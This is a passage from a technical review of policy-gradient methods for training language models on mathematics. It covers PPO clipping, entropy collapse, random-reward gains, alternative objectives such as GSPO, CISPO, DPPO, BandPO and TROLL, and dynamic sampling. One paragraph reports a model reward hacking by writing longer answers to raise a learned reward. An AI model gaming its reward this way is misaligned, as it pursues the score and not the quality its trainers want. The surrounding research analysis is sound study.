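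With equal upper and lower clipping limits, entropy also fell in small Llama and OLMo models. In Qwen, it fell whether the probability of a reward was 30%, 50% or 70%, and also when rewards were drawn from a normal distribution instead of coin flips. Adding a reference penalty did not remove the effects of the two limits. The bias therefore occurs in more than one model family and with more than one distribution of random rewards, but all these random-reward runs used models of about 1 billion parameters.

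These experiments isolate the effect of clipping on entropy well. They cannot measure how useful Clip-Higher is in normal training, because each reward is a coin flip, so a rare correct solution gets no more reward on average than a rare mistake.

### Can clipping teach a model mathematics?

In 2025 Rulin Shao and colleagues reported large gains on MATH-500 when they trained Qwen's mathematics models with random rewards, which carry no information about whether an answer is correct. Most other model families improved little or not at all.

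Their explanation was that the upper clipping limit reinforces the methods the model already uses most often. This would also account for the difference between model families, since reinforcing those methods helps only if they work well.

Chen and colleagues tested whether clipping caused the gains by switching it off. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, 16 answers per problem and no reference penalty, copying most of Shao's settings. Many of the unclipped runs still improved, which should not have happened if clipping were the cause.

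They then tried tighter limits, with six runs each at ε = 0.15 and ε = 0.1. Some runs failed to improve, but the successful ones reached about 70% on MATH-500 regardless of how strong the clipping was. Clipping is therefore not necessary for the gains, at least in this model.

Chen and colleagues go further and suggest that clipping can hurt, because some runs with ε at 0.2 declined while unclipped runs often improved. The evidence is weak because individual runs varied a great deal and runs at every clipping strength could reach the same accuracy.

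Entropy responded much more consistently. It fell steadily with clipping and rose without it, even though clipping never affected more than 0.2% of tokens. Clipping did not determine whether accuracy improved.

Clipping did matter for stability in another model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Without clipping, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, but around step 150 its gradients exploded and its accuracy collapsed. The model also improved when trained with clipping. This is only one failure without clipping, but it agrees with the Countdown experiments, in which removing the mask made training unstable.

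### Memorised answers and other explanations

If clipping does not explain the gains, data contamination may. Wu and colleagues argued in 2025 that material from MATH-500 had leaked into the training data of Qwen's mathematics models. On this view, training with random rewards makes the model more likely to reproduce memorised solutions, which raises its score without improving its reasoning.

Chen and colleagues accept that the test may be contaminated but doubt that this explains the gains. They point out that R1-Distill-Llama-8B improved by a similar amount, while the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, whose training data may also have included the test, did not.

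Chen and colleagues say in their main text that the Llama model's base and its teacher both show contamination on MATH-500, but in an appendix they list Llama among the uncontaminated families. If the main text is right, the Llama model's improvement cannot rule out memorisation. They also report gains for QwQ-32B, but that model comes from the Qwen team too. The failure of the smaller Qwen model shows that contamination is not always enough to produce gains.

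New problems provide a better test because the model cannot have memorised their answers. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, generated arithmetic word problems and used them to train checkpoints saved at successive points in the training of OLMo-2, a 7-billion-parameter model. One checkpoint started at 13.5% accuracy and gained an average of 26.8 percentage points from random rewards. Four of its eight runs finished between 59% and 77.5%. Leaked test answers therefore cannot fully explain the gains from random rewards.

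The checkpoint came shortly after the developers switched from broad web text to a curated mixture with more task-specific material. Practice with similar problems may therefore have helped, even though the exact answers were new. The effect was also unreliable across twelve checkpoints from this later phase. The average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to the gain of 26.8, and only three checkpoints gained more than 10 points.

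Chen and colleagues offer an explanation based on the model's accuracy. Random rewards sometimes favour wrong answers and sometimes fail to favour right ones. They measure the damage as the total advantage that correct answers should have received minus what they actually received. For n correct answers in a group of G,

average damage = n(G − n) / G

The damage is 4 when eight of 16 answers are correct and 1.75 when 14 are. Its variance also falls, which may explain why training is steadier for stronger models.

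The formula does not explain why accuracy should rise. Accurate rewards give correct answers a total advantage of n(G − n)/G, which equals the average damage, so random rewards give them a total advantage of zero on average, whether the model is strong or weak. The damage is smaller for a group with 14 correct answers only because accurate rewards would have given those answers less advantage, and it is equally small for a group with two correct answers. Chen and colleagues also split the damage by type of mistake. The balance between the types changes as models improve, but random rewards still do not favour correct answers on average.

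Mao and colleagues tested whether the accuracy of the sampled answers fully explained the gains. They took one checkpoint from the end of OLMo-2's first training phase and another from early in the next, and trained both on the same answers with the same random rewards. Each checkpoint wrote one set of answers, and there were 16 paired runs per set. On the earlier checkpoint's answers, the earlier model gained 0.6 points on average and the later one 4.5. On the later checkpoint's answers, they gained 2.9 and 13.7 points. The gains therefore depended on the model being trained as well as on the quality of the answers.

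Another experiment replaced the problems with random tokens. When the prompt still included an instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning, one checkpoint's score on real problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, it stayed between 14.5% and 23% in all 32 runs. The training prompts contained no mathematics to learn from, so the gain probably came from making existing skills easier to use.

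That seems the best current explanation of random-reward gains, although it leaves the mechanism open. Mao and colleagues suggest that the model may only be learning to produce its answers more reliably. Their comparisons vary the checkpoint and the prompt but not the clipping range, so they do not rule out that clipping contributes. The direct evidence against the clipping explanation still comes from the unclipped runs by Chen and colleagues.

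Some of the disagreement may also come from different experimental settings. Oertell and colleagues found in 2025 that random rewards did not consistently improve reasoning and could make it worse. Chen and colleagues point out that Oertell's group used a learning rate one-fifth as large, half the batch size, different training problems and a limit of 1,024 tokens per answer. Shao's prompt also left out the usual instruction to put the final answer in a box, and Qwen's mathematics models are sensitive to such details. A model can score higher by learning the expected format, but Chen and colleagues included the instruction and still saw improvements.

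### Is preserving entropy the same as improving the model?

Clip-Higher is based on the idea that higher entropy lets a model keep finding new solutions and so learn more. The experiments partly support this. Removing the upper clipping limit preserved entropy and raised pass@32, and loosening it improved accuracy in aligned Qwen3 models and in the ablations from *Scaling Up RL*.

Chen and colleagues saw accuracy rise both when entropy fell and when it rose, and they conclude that entropy has no direct causal relationship with performance. On harder training problems from past AIME competitions, clipping still lowered entropy, but accuracy drifted without improving much. Without clipping, entropy rose, and some runs improved while others got worse.

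This is convincing evidence that a change in entropy does not guarantee a change in accuracy in either direction, but it does not show that entropy is unimportant when rewards are correct. The usual argument for preserving entropy is that a varied policy will occasionally find a new solution, which the reward can then reinforce. Random rewards do not favor correct solutions, so an experiment that uses them could not detect this benefit even if it were large.

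The ablations in *Scaling Up RL* are more relevant because they used correct rewards. Raising ε_high to 0.4 and lowering ε_low to 0.1 both preserved entropy, but only raising ε_high improved scores, which suggests that entropy alone doesn't determine how well the model learns. One possible reason is that a tighter lower limit keeps rare tokens in wrong answers, including real mistakes, from losing as much probability, while a looser upper limit lets rare tokens in right answers gain more.

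Alternatively, entropy may help only up to a point, and ε_low = 0.1 may have raised it past that point. Entropy exploded at that value in the grid of settings that Park and colleagues tested, and *DAPO* associates very high entropy with gibberish. A run at ε_low = 0.15 could help distinguish the two explanations. No number of repeated runs is reported for the ablations, so the difference could also be partly noise.

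The link between entropy and pass@32 is stronger, but it may come partly from the sampling method. Park and colleagues sampled test answers from every model at the same temperature, and at a fixed temperature a higher-entropy policy gives more varied answers. Sampling the low-entropy model at a higher temperature might recover some of the missing variety. If it recovered all the variety, the higher-entropy model would have learned nothing extra about how to solve the problems.

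Variety could still help later training. A group of answers to a hard problem produces a reward gradient only if at least one answer is correct, and pass@k measures how often that happens in k attempts. A policy with higher pass@k on hard training problems therefore gets more groups it can learn from. But in the runs without an upper limit, this advantage had not raised average accuracy by step 210.

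## Experiments that replace the ratio test

Changing the clipping range doesn't change the test, which still compares each token's ratio with a fixed limit. Several groups have replaced the test itself, and many of them used Clip-Higher, an improved version of clipping, as the baseline.

### One ratio for the whole answer

Zheng and colleagues, who consider token-level ratios too noisy, calculate a single ratio per answer in Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO):

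answer ratio = [ π_current(answer) / π_old(answer) ]^(1 / number of tokens)

The test uses the geometric mean of the token ratios in an answer. If this mean is above the clipping range when the advantage is positive, or below it when the advantage is negative, the whole answer loses its gradient. Otherwise, every token in the answer gets the same weight.

Averaging keeps the answer ratio very close to 1, so the limits are 0.9997 and 1.0004, compared with 0.8 and 1.27 in the GRPO baseline. These limits are less strict than they look, because a 1,000-token answer can become 1.49 times as likely before it loses its gradient, and a 10,000-token answer about 55 times as likely.

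Zheng and colleagues compared GSPO with GRPO on a model built from Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base, with four updates per batch and carefully tuned clipping limits for GRPO. For the same amount of computation, GSPO scored higher on the training problems and on benchmarks including AIME 2024.

GSPO achieved its gain while clipping about a hundred times as many tokens as GRPO. Zheng and colleagues conclude that GRPO's token-level gradients are noisy and use samples inefficiently. At the least, the share of clipped tokens is a poor predictor of how much a run can learn. But GSPO also changes the weights on the tokens it keeps, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gain came from clipping whole answers.

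Some of GSPO's advantage may be specific to mixture-of-experts models such as Qwen3-30B-A3B, which send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, called experts. After a single update, about 10% of the experts that Qwen3-30B-A3B selects for the same answer are different, which makes token ratios fluctuate sharply. GRPO trained properly only when the team forced the current model to reuse the old policy's choice of experts, which GSPO did not need.

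GSPO has also done much worse than GRPO. In *TROLL*, Becker, Freymuth and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics, and its final success rate on the training problems was 67% with clipped GRPO and 0% with clipped GSPO. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the rates were 44% and 16%. GSPO's clipping range is hundreds of times narrower than GRPO's, so it may need more careful tuning.

### Keeping every token's gradient

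*MiniMax-M1* (2025), the report on a 456-billion-parameter reasoning model, traces poor early results with GRPO to clipping. Words such as "However", "Wait" and "Recheck", which often mark a change of approach, had low probabilities in the base model. Their ratios rose quickly, so clipping removed them from the gradient after the first of 16 updates on each batch. The developers found Clip-Higher less effective in this setup.

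Their alternative, Clipped IS-weight Policy Optimization (CISPO), limits the multiplier in the gradient and drops the mask:

gradient = min(ratio, cap) × A × ∇ log π(token | text so far)

When a reinforced token's ratio reaches 5, PPO gives it no gradient, unclipped training multiplies its gradient by 5, and CISPO with a cap of 2 multiplies it by 2. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes this cap as accepting some bias to reduce noise. CISPO also still applies a gradient to a token however far its probability has moved.

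In its developers' test on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, CISPO matched DAPO's AIME 2024 score in half as many training steps. A much larger comparison by a separate group, *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, supports the result. It trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics and fitted a curve to its accuracy on 1,000 held-out problems to estimate where each method would level off. CISPO and GSPO were both estimated to level off at a much higher accuracy than DAPO's clipped objective, and CISPO was slightly ahead of GSPO late in training. A recipe built on CISPO then ran stably for 100,000 GPU-hours, with the training engine up to eight updates ahead of the engine generating answers.

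Other groups have seen CISPO collapse. Qi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 1,460 problems that it could already solve, so a stable method should approach 100% accuracy. Under CISPO, the probabilities from the training and inference engines drifted apart and performance collapsed. CISPO also collapsed on Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base.

Numerical precision may explain the disagreement. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* followed the MiniMax team in computing the model's output layer at higher precision in both engines, which reduces the mismatch between them. That change alone raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. The recipe was also stable on a mixture-of-experts model, which shows that CISPO does not always collapse on that architecture. Running CISPO on the 30-billion-parameter model with and without the higher precision would test the precision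 explanation directly.

### Limits that depend on a token's probability

Because a fixed limit on the ratio treats rare and common tokens so differently, Qi and colleagues limit the change in probability directly in Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO). The simplest version is:

mask = 0 if the update pushes the ratio further from 1 and |π_current − π_old| > δ, and 1 otherwise

The difference between the two probabilities is the total variation between the two policies if we group all other tokens together. A version that tracks the 20 most likely tokens performed about the same. Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* that DPPO is equivalent to clipping with a different ε for each token, equal to δ divided by the token's old probability.

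Li and colleagues also give each token its own limits in BandPO, but derive them from a KL divergence. For a token with old probability p, BandPO allows any ratio r that satisfies

−p × log r − (1 − p) × log[ (1 − p × r) / (1 − p) ] ≤ δ

The left-hand side is the smallest KL divergence possible for this change in the token's probability. The divergence reaches this minimum when the probabilities of all other tokens stay in the same proportion to one another.

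In the earlier example, training reinforces a rare token, whose probability has risen from 0.0001 to 0.01, and suppresses a common one, whose probability has fallen from 0.99 to 0.80. The table shows the probability at which each rule would stop updating each token and whether the rule still allows another update.

| Rule | Rare token stops at | Further update from 0.01 | Common token stops at | Further update from 0.80 |
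|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, ε = 0.2 | 0.00012 | blocked | 0.79 | allowed |
| DPPO, δ = 0.15 | 0.15 | allowed | 0.84 | blocked |
| BandPO, δ = 0.05 | 0.05 | allowed | 0.92 | blocked |

DPPO and BandPO reverse both of PPO's decisions, although the reversal for the common token depends on the threshold, because DPPO with δ = 0.2 would allow a further update. The rules differ much less for tokens with mid-range probabilities. A reinforced token that starts at a probability of 0.5 can rise to 0.60 under PPO, 0.64 under Clip-Higher and about 0.65 under either DPPO or BandPO.

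### What happened in the DPPO runs

On the 1,460 solvable problems, DPPO reached nearly perfect accuracy, while training with no mask collapsed. Qi and colleagues then looked for the smallest restriction that would prevent the collapse. They found that they only needed to block updates on suppressed tokens whose probability had already fallen by at least 0.5, which made up at most 0.5% of updates. When they raised the threshold to 0.8, training collapsed again.

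This is strong evidence that a few large drops in probability can ruin a run, but it does not favour DPPO over PPO. A token whose probability has fallen by 0.5 has a ratio of at most 0.5, so a lower clipping limit of 0.8 would also block it, provided both rules measured the fall from the same probabilities. The restriction failed when Qi and colleagues measured the fall from recomputed probabilities instead.

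A separate experiment with a 1.7-billion-parameter model removed the clipping limits only for tokens with a probability below 0.1. Removing just the upper limit kept entropy high but barely sped up learning. Removing just the lower limit sped up early learning, but entropy later collapsed and the reward fell. Removing both gave fast and stable training. The entropy results match the theorem by Park and colleagues. The experiment also shows why a rule that loosens both limits for low-probability tokens might do better than Clip-Higher, which loosens only the upper one.

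Qi and colleagues report that DPPO learned faster and finished with better scores than GRPO with Clip-Higher in five larger setups. GRPO became unstable or collapsed in one of these setups, which used a Qwen3-30B-A3B model already trained for reasoning.

### Stricter limits early in an answer

A change to one token affects the context of every token after it, so earlier changes affect more of the answer. Mao and colleagues at Tencent therefore modified DPPO to create Cumulative Prefix-divergence Policy Optimization (CPPO), published in June 2026. Its limit on each token loosens steadily through the answer, from 0.15 at the start to about 0.19 at the end for most of their models. CPPO also keeps a running total of how far the policy has moved on the preceding tokens, and tightens the current token's limit when that total is high.

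The experiments compared several methods on four Qwen3 models. The table gives the best average accuracy each method reached on AIME 2024, 2025 and 2026 within the same number of training steps.

| Method | 1.7B, post-trained | 1.7B base | 8B base | 30B-A3B base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO with Clip-Higher | 27.9 | 8.9 | 24.0 | 38.2 |
| CISPO | 28.8 | 11.9 | 29.6 | collapsed |
| DPPO | 28.2 | 10.9 | 28.9 | 49.2 |
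| CPPO | 31.9 | 12.8 | 31.1 | 54.8 |

DPPO beat GRPO by 11 points on the largest model but by only 0.3 points on the post-trained 1.7-billion-parameter model. Xiangxin Zhou co-authored both the DPPO and CPPO papers, so this comparison is not a fully independent test of DPPO.

Each of CPPO's two changes improved on DPPO when used alone, and using both worked best. Mao and colleagues also assigned the same set of per-token limits to random positions, which lowered accuracy. This suggests that the gain depends on the order of the limits, not just on varying them. The limits differ by only 25% from start to end, and this test used only one small model, so the result needs replication.

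### Mixed evidence for BandPO

Li and colleagues tested BandPO on four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, making four updates per batch and repeating each experiment three times. Average accuracy on three mathematics competitions was 0.8 to 3.1 points higher than with Clip-Higher. The largest gain was on a 7-billion-parameter model, from 48.4% with Clip-Higher to 51.4% with BandPO. Ordinary GRPO repeatedly collapsed at around step 340 on the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

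The gains depend partly on the choice of δ. On the 3-billion-parameter model, BandPO scored 22.0% at δ = 0.05, but 20.4% at 0.03 and 20.3% at 0.10, about the same as Clip-Higher's 20.5%. Li and colleagues recommend 0.05 based on these same competitions, so the results probably overstate how well that setting works. On the 7-billion-parameter model, BandPO beat Clip-Higher at all three values.

On the 3-billion-parameter model, BandPO clipped about as many tokens as ordinary GRPO, but its entropy settled near 0.2, compared with 0.02 for GRPO. BandPO almost never clipped reinforced tokens with probabilities below 0.2. In the first 50 steps of GRPO, such tokens made up as much as 60% of clipped tokens, and entropy fell quickly. The effect of clipping on entropy therefore depends heavily on which tokens it blocks. But Clip-Higher kept entropy similarly stable, so preventing the fall did not require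 replacing the ratio test.

BandPO's tighter limits on common tokens may help too. When Li and colleagues loosened these limits to match Clip-Higher's, average accuracy fell by 0.2 to 1.5 points on all four models.

### Pulling the policy back

TROLL, the method from Becker and colleagues, pulls the policy back when it has moved too far, which clipping and DPPO's mask do not do. It checks the KL divergence between the old and current next-token distributions at every position. If the divergence exceeds a limit, TROLL calculates the distribution within the limit that is closest to the current one, and uses it in the training objective. A penalty pulls the model's actual output towards this corrected distribution.

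Storing probabilities for a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens at every position would take too much memory. TROLL keeps at most 64 tokens per position, and 5 to 10 usually cover 99.999% of the probability.

On Qwen3-8B with GRPO, TROLL raised the success rate from 64.0% to 69.1% on held-out problems from the training source and from 54.1% to 55.1% on a collection of other mathematics tests. For code, Becker and colleagues report gains of 7 to 18 points across Qwen3 models. TROLL also preserved more entropy. With TROLL, GSPO reached 73.6% on the training problems, compared with zero with clipping. TROLL constrained about as many tokens as clipping did, so its advantage did not come from constraining more of them.

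Çağatan, Akgün and colleagues (2026), in *Clipping-Free Policy Optimization for Large Language Models*, use a simpler correction. Their method, CFPO, replaces clipping with a quadratic penalty:

objective = ratio × A − |A| × (ratio − 1)² / (2ε)

For a reinforced token, this objective peaks at a ratio of 1 + ε, where clipping would remove the gradient. The gradient shrinks gradually as the ratio approaches that point and reverses beyond it.

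CFPO's penalty still depends on each token's ratio, so it does not solve the problem with rare tokens. With ε = 0.2, the penalty would reverse the gradient of the rare token in the example and make it 494 times as strong. The common token would keep 4% of its gradient.

Yao and colleagues multiply the quadratic term by the token's old probability, so the penalty depends on how much probability has moved. With a threshold of 0.15, the rare token would keep 93% of its gradient, and the common token's gradient would reverse at about a quarter of its original strength. In six experimental settings, their method matched or beat the best accuracy of every baseline, including DPPO. They found that most of the benefit came from the correction beyond the limit. Their stated threshold of 12.5 seems inconsistent with that explanation. A probability can't change by more than 1, so no gradient would ever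 reverse unless the threshold is on a different scale from the formula.

### How often can a run reuse its answers?

Çağatan and colleagues varied how off-policy the training was by using each set of answers between 1 and 16 times. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. GRPO became unstable at about eight uses and had collapsed in most setups by 16. CFPO lost entropy more slowly and stayed stable for longer, but it also broke down at 16 uses for the smallest and largest models.

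Training that stayed stable for longer did not generally produce better answers. GRPO and CFPO had similar accuracy on MATH-500. On grade-school mathematics, GRPO did better with the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter models, partly because CFPO more often produced unfinished answers or switched to an unintended language.

Splitting fresh answers into as many as eight mini-batches did not cause collapse by itself. Reusing answers was more damaging, and combining the two was worse still. With more mini-batches, GRPO could collapse when each answer was used only four times. Results from heavy reuse therefore may not apply to systems like *DAPO*, which uses each answer once.

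### A learned reward and longer answers

Çağatan and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model against a reward model, a neural network that predicts which answers people will prefer. Answers grew longer as the reward rose under clipping, but their length stayed stable with the quadratic penalty.

On AlpacaEval, where another language model compares answers, the clipped model had a slightly higher raw win rate than CFPO (18.2% against 17.1%). After correcting for length, its win rate was 7.3% and CFPO's was 11.3%. Its score on a test of following exact instructions fell from 59.6 to 47.0, while CFPO's fell only to 55.6. The clipped model had partly learned to earn reward by writing longer answers, which is a mild form of reward hacking.

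CFPO also learned more slowly, and a run with clipping and a lower learning rate might have avoided some of the same damage. Faster reward growth does not always bring longer answers. DPPO raised a learned reward faster than GRPO, and its AlpacaEval win rate was slightly higher with the length correction (80.9%) than without it (79.9%).

### Does ratio clipping cause collapse?

Some of these papers use "collapse" for a fall in entropy and others for a fall in reward or accuracy. The case against clipping is stronger for the fall in entropy. A tight upper limit on the probabilities of rare tokens speeds up that fall, as expected from the derivations, and BandPO largely avoids it by letting those probabilities rise further. Clip-Higher does much the same by changing one number.

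Reward collapse is harder to blame on the ratio test because training can also fail without any limits. When Yao and colleagues removed all limits, performance dropped in three of their six settings. On Qwen3-4B-Base, accuracy fell from 25% to 17%.

The more likely cause is a growing gap between the policy that generated the answers and the policy being trained, and the methods differ in how large a gap they tolerate. Becker and colleagues found that clipping performed worse as larger batches made the data staler, while TROLL still performed well.

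Clipping can still hurt training in some conditions. Yao and colleagues found that ratio-based methods often collapsed when they used low-precision arithmetic, which widens the mismatch between engines. In some of their experiments, training without any limit did well, while a hard mask or ratio-based limit reduced performance. Most of the other comparisons show only that a replacement works better at a given level of off-policy training, often with settings chosen by the replacement's developers.

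### When PPO clipping is good enough

PPO clipping needs only two probabilities per token and a comparison with a fixed limit. TROLL must store and correct parts of the full token distributions, and the KL version of BandPO needs a numerical solver or a lookup table. Both add little overhead to training a large model, but they give engineers more code to maintain. Extra code is a weak objection to CFPO, which takes a one-line change, and to the simplest version of DPPO.

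A better reason to keep clipping is that the choice of rule matters little when training is nearly on-policy. When training is fully on-policy, no limit has any effect, and CFPO and GRPO are identical. After a few updates on fresh answers, most ratios should still be close to 1, so a new rule can improve little.

The case for replacing clipping is strongest when the data are stale or when the training and inference engines compute different probabilities for the same tokens, as they often do with mixture-of-experts models and low-precision arithmetic. Making only one update per batch does not remove this mismatch.

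## Experiments that filter or reuse groups with identical rewards

*DAPO* reports a larger gain from dynamic sampling than from any of its other techniques. The developers added the techniques to plain GRPO one at a time and measured accuracy on AIME 2024 after each addition.

| Training recipe | AIME 2024 accuracy |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30% |
| + ignore truncated answers | 36% |
| + Clip-Higher | 38% |
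| + gradual penalty for long answers | 41% |
| + equal weight for every token | 42% |
| + dynamic sampling | 50% |

The final gain of eight points is probably real, because chance variation in the sampled answers gives the difference between two of these scores a standard error of at most 2.3 points. It is less clear whether dynamic sampling would add eight points to a different recipe.

The developers added the filter last, so the table shows its effect only with the other four changes already in place. The table covers six of the 32 possible combinations of the five changes. Of those four, the one added just before the filter, equal token weights, may matter most. It lets long answers from unanimous groups dilute the update, and the filter removes those answers. Part of the eight-point gain may therefore come from fixing a problem that equal token weights had made worse.

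The last recipe also needs more generated answers per update, but *DAPO* does not report how many. A separate comparison on a baseline recipe isolates the filter better. The run with dynamic sampling reached the same accuracy in fewer updates and less time, but *DAPO* again does not report the number of answers generated.

### Tests that change only the filter

In December 2025, *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* reached the opposite conclusion. It trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on Countdown puzzles with and without dynamic sampling, using eight answers per puzzle. After accuracy peaked at around step 75, the run with dynamic sampling did worse. Dynamic sampling also increased computation time per step by more than 25%.

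The filtered run had a higher surrogate objective despite its lower accuracy. The paper concludes that filtering makes the model optimise for something other than the task. A simpler explanation may be that groups with identical rewards contribute zero to the surrogate, so removing them can raise its average without changing what the model learns.

The paper's explanation for the lower accuracy does not fit the method in *DAPO*. It describes a filter that removes all the correct answers to a prompt, after which a poor answer can look better than the group average. The filter in *DAPO* removes only whole groups, and with a right-or-wrong reward, a wrong answer in a mixed group always has a negative advantage. Either the explanation is mistaken or the experiment used a different filter and so provides little evidence about dynamic sampling.

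The paper's benchmark results do not show whether dynamic sampling helps. DAPO without dynamic sampling scored 53.3% on grade-school mathematics, compared with 50.8% for GRPO, but there is no matching score for DAPO with it.

Ellison and colleagues ran a better-controlled test in 2026, keeping the rest of the recipe fixed and training each model three times. They used the version of dynamic sampling that redraws the same prompt.

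| Model and task | All groups kept | Dynamic sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, mathematics | 37.7% | 38.5% |
| 4B, mathematics | 48.1% | 48.7% |
| 1.7B, logic puzzles | 17.1% | 17.7% |
| 4B, logic puzzles | 21.1% | 21.6% |

All four gains are smaller than one point. Filtering required generating 1.48 times as many groups per update, so a run without it could have made about 48% more updates from the same number of answers.

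These results suggest that the eight-point gain in *DAPO* is a poor guide to how much other systems would improve. They do not contradict that gain, because the model in *DAPO* was at least eight times as large and its answers could be up to 20,480 tokens long, compared with 3,072 here.

### Accuracy per update and per generated answer

The measured benefit of filtering depends on whether a comparison equalizes gradient updates or generated answers. *No Prompt Left Behind* (Le, Jeon and colleagues, 2025) compares dynamic sampling with GRPO both at an equal number of generated answers and at an equal number of updates. Matching the updates took roughly three to five times as many answers. The table gives average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks.

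| Model | GRPO | Dynamic sampling, same number of answers | Dynamic sampling, same number of updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 31.1% | 30.6% | 32.9% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 49.9% | 35.1% | 49.6% |

For the smaller model, dynamic sampling scored nearly two points higher than the other method after the same number of updates, but slightly lower after both had generated the same number of answers. For the larger model, it gave no improvement at equal numbers of updates and scored 15 points lower at equal numbers of answers.

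The larger loss probably occurred because the 8-billion-parameter model initially solved fewer than 5% of the problems in each batch. Most groups therefore contained only wrong answers. The filter had to discard many groups to fill each early batch, so the run could make few updates before it used up its budget.

The time added by extra sampling may not be proportional to the number of extra answers, and *DAPO* predicts little delay. Zhao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured the delay with a 1.5-billion-parameter model in *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization*. Generation took 104 seconds per step under GRPO and 192 seconds under DAPO, and the whole step went from 122 to 212 seconds. Generation time nearly doubled, as it would if the system had to wait for a second round of long answers.

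With steps that much slower, a filtered run saves time only if it reaches the same accuracy in less than about 58% as many steps. The baseline run in *DAPO* may have met that condition, since it finished sooner, but Ellison and colleagues found only small gains, so it is doubtful that their models did.

### Is filtering more than a larger learning rate?

Discarding groups with identical rewards can enlarge the average gradient, which under plain gradient descent has the same effect as raising the learning rate. AdamW mostly cancels that change, so the main benefit of refilling the batch is lower gradient noise.

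To estimate roughly how much the lower noise helps, suppose one group in four is mixed and noise dominates the gradient. A filtered update then uses four times as many answers and four times as many mixed groups as an unfiltered one. Averaging over four times as many mixed groups halves the noise relative to the signal. AdamW keeps the step about the same length, so the useful part of the step doubles.

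For the same number of generated answers, the filtered run makes a quarter as many updates as the unfiltered run, but each makes twice as much progress. Its total progress is therefore half as large, and doubling its learning rate makes up the difference. The random movement in the updates then also matches, because a quarter as many random steps, each twice as long, spread equally far.

By this calculation, filtering acts like a larger batch rather than a larger learning rate, which would increase the random part of every step as much as the useful part. But when each method uses a suitable learning rate, filtering should neither help nor hurt much per generated answer. This is consistent with the proof by Che and colleagues that filtering leaves the expected effect per generated answer unchanged.

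Comparisons at a single learning rate can therefore understate the benefit of filtering when they match the number of generated answers, and overstate it when they match the number of updates. Ellison et al. and Zhao et al. both used a learning rate of one millionth for every method. A fair test would tune the learning rate separately for filtered training, unfiltered training and unfiltered training with larger batches, all with the same number of generated answers.

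Filtering lets the system skip the gradient calculation for unanimous groups if the objective has no penalty or bonus terms. This could save significant time, since Le and colleagues found that generation took only about half of each training step.

Gan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Hard Prompts*, argue that filtering also changes the balance between right and wrong answers. For a prompt with a 10% success rate and groups of eight, they prove that filtering multiplies the average size of a wrong answer's advantage by 1.92 but barely changes the average for right answers. They conclude that the model learns to avoid its observed mistakes instead of building on its rare successes.

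The theorem is correct, but the conclusion does not follow from it. Before filtering, 48% of the wrong answers to such a prompt are in all-wrong groups and have an advantage of zero. Removing those zeros raises the average magnitude of the advantage among wrong answers, but every answer in a mixed group keeps the same advantage, and the positive and negative advantages in each group still cancel.

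As a remedy, Gan and colleagues propose doubling the advantage of right answers in groups where fewer than half are right. This raised average accuracy by about five points over the best of GRPO, DAPO and GSPO, with both 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. The result is good evidence for giving rare successes more weight, whether or not filtering had weakened them. Doubling also makes training depend more on single answers, because the advantage of a lone success among sixteen answers rises from 3.87 to 7.75.

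### Predicting mixed groups before generating them

Dynamic sampling detects that a group has identical rewards only after generating it. If a system could predict which prompts will produce groups with mixed rewards, it could avoid most of that wasted computation.

DEPO, a method by Zhao and colleagues, filters prompts before the policy generates answers. A small language model, BERT, reads each question and predicts the share of answers that the policy will get right. BERT learns from the results of the same training run. For the first 100 steps, the policy trains on every prompt while BERT learns. After that, the policy generates answers only for prompts with a predicted success rate between 0.2 and 0.8.

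Training BERT only to minimise ordinary prediction error would push many of its estimates towards the average, making very easy and very hard prompts look alike. The training objective therefore also penalises ranking two prompts in the wrong order. BERT also learns to predict how unlikely the question's text is under the policy. Removing the ranking penalty lowered the policy's accuracy by 0.6 points, and removing the likelihood prediction lowered it by 1.4.

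The main comparison used a 1.5-billion-parameter model and averaged accuracy over five mathematics benchmarks.

| Method | Average accuracy | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 37.9% | 528 |
| DAPO | 39.8% | 905 |
| GRPO with DEPO | 39.4% | 530 |
| DAPO with DEPO instead of dynamic sampling | 40.3% | 530 |

The last recipe was the most accurate and used 41% less compute than DAPO. But there is no result for DAPO with neither filter, so DAPO's other techniques may account for much of the gain over GRPO. With a 7-billion-parameter model, DEPO added only 0.3, 0.8 and 1.5 points on three training sets. The gain was smallest on the set where most problems already suited the model.

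Zhao and colleagues also report higher training rewards with DEPO than with GRPO. This is weak evidence of better learning, because removing hard prompts raises the average reward even if the model stays the same.

DEPO's range also excludes useful prompts. At a success rate of 0.1, 57% of groups of eight are mixed, but DEPO would reject every prompt with that success rate even if its predictor were perfect. DEPO therefore selects prompts by difficulty as well as saving computation. Accuracy improved as the filter became stricter, until about 41% of prompts were rejected, and fell when the filter became stricter still.

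Ellison and colleagues try to predict which prompts will become useful later. Their method, Aperture, first trains a copy of the model on 512 prompts for six passes. It then samples four answers to every prompt from the original model and four from the copy, and scores each prompt as follows:

score = (chance of a mixed group for the copy) × (fall in the chance of an all-wrong group)

Of the two prompts compared earlier, the one whose success rate rises from 0.05 to 0.20 scores 0.41, while the one whose rate rises from 0.55 to 0.92 scores only 0.001. The main run then samples high-scoring prompts more often but can still draw any prompt.

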